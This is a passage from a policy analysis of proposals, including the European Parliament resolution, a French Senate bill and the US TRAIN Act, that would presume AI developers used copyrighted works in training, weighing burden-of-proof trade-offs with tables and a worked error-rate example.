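More practically, the resolution also suggests that a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office, could receive the details of what providers used, notify rightsholders, and assess whether providers had met their duties. This kind of inside access would let a photographer get an answer without seeing anyone else's data. The resolution is less consistent on secrecy. One passage says that information about third-party content is not a trade secret, while another tells the Commission to take trade secrets into account.

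The European Commission replied before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* lists the paragraph on the presumption among those it answers, but never mentions the presumption itself, and so neither accepts nor rejects the Parliament's idea. It describes the public summary and says that the AI Office will assess whether summaries conform to the template. The Commission also promises to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need, and to look at ways of strengthening their position when they enforce their rights.

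In the meantime, the Commission points rightsholders to an existing directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, particularly Article 8, which lets courts order companies to provide information about the origin of infringing goods and services. Article 6 may be more useful because it lets a court order the other side to produce evidence, but the claimant must first present reasonably available evidence that supports the claim. GEMA could do this easily with its lyrics, but it is hard to see what evidence Like Company could have presented about training.

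Two national bills use narrower triggers. Under a bill that French senators introduced in December 2025, a court would presume that a developer had used a work if some clue from the system's development, deployment or output made that plausible. In the United States, the TRAIN Act, which senators reintroduced in July 2025, would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work subpoena the relevant training records. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work.

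| Proposal | What triggers the presumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution | Failure to meet transparency duties in full | Catches nearly every developer if the duties include a list of all works |
| French Senate bill | A clue that makes use plausible | Courts would have to decide how strong the clue must be |
| US TRAIN Act | Failure to answer a subpoena | Does little about a developer that answers falsely |

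The French version of the presumption seems best suited to the evidence outsiders can get. A positive membership inference test on several hundred of a publisher's articles, or an entry for the developer's crawler in the publisher's server logs, may be too weak to prove use but strong enough to justify asking for the developer's records. The American version is safer for developers, because they can avoid the presumption by answering the request.

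### Whether the developer should have to prove its innocence

One reason for a presumption against the developer is that only the developer has the training records. A novelist might pay experts €100,000 to test a closed model and still have only a suggestive result, while a developer with a searchable index of its training data might answer the same question for €50. These figures are invented, but the difference in cost is real, and it makes sense to put the burden on the party that can find the answer cheaply. The presumption also gives developers a reason to keep good records, since missing ones would count against them.

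Courts sometimes reason this way without a new law, as the American judge did in the case over Anthropic's pirated books. The Product Liability Directive applies the same idea to defendants who withhold evidence, so a presumption of use would extend a familiar principle to copyright.

The main objection is that an innocent developer would have to prove it did not use a work. It can search its data for a novel and find nothing, but the claimant can answer that the search missed a translation or a paraphrase, or that the developer deleted a dataset beforehand. No existing technical proof can rule out all of these possibilities for a large model. An innocent developer that lost such a case would pay for works it never used, and some developers would settle weak claims to avoid the expense of fighting them. The risk is greatest for small companies that relied on public datasets that others compiled.

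How serious this is depends mainly on what the developer has to show. Suppose 1,000 publishers each claim that a provider trained on their archives, and it did so in 600 cases. If the publishers have to prove use and 5% of those with true claims can do so, 570 true claims fail. Now suppose that the court presumes use, and the provider can never rebut a true claim:

| Rule | True claims that fail | False claims that succeed |
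|---|---|---|
| Publishers must prove use | 570 | 0 |
| Presumption, and the provider can rebut 90% of false claims | 0 | 40 |
| Presumption, and the provider can rebut only 10% of false claims | 0 | 360 |

The middle rule produces far fewer mistakes than the first. The last rule also produces fewer than the first, but hundreds of innocent defendants lose under it, which would be hard to accept in most legal systems. A provider could also defeat some true claims by hiding a dataset, so the zeros are too low.

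A court could get close to the middle rule by accepting a documented search of the complete training data as enough to rebut the presumption, unless the claimant has specific evidence against it. A court-appointed expert could run the search, so neither side would have to trust the other and the data would stay confidential. If the developer had deposited a hash of the dataset before training, the expert could also check that nobody had altered the dataset since.

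The presumption would also establish only that the provider used a work, not that the use was unlawful. If the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's view, training on lawfully accessible works will generally be legal in the EU unless the owner has opted out. A publisher that never opted out would then gain nothing by showing that a provider trained on its articles, unless the provider obtained them illegally or the model memorised them. The presumption would help most where an owner did opt out and suspects that the provider ignored it.

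Small developers would need some protection whichever rule applies. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model has no records of the model's pre-training, so it would be unfair to presume that the start-up used every work the original developer might have used. The AI Act already limits such companies' documentation duties to their own modifications, and a presumption could have the same limit. The original developer would then have to answer for the pre-training.
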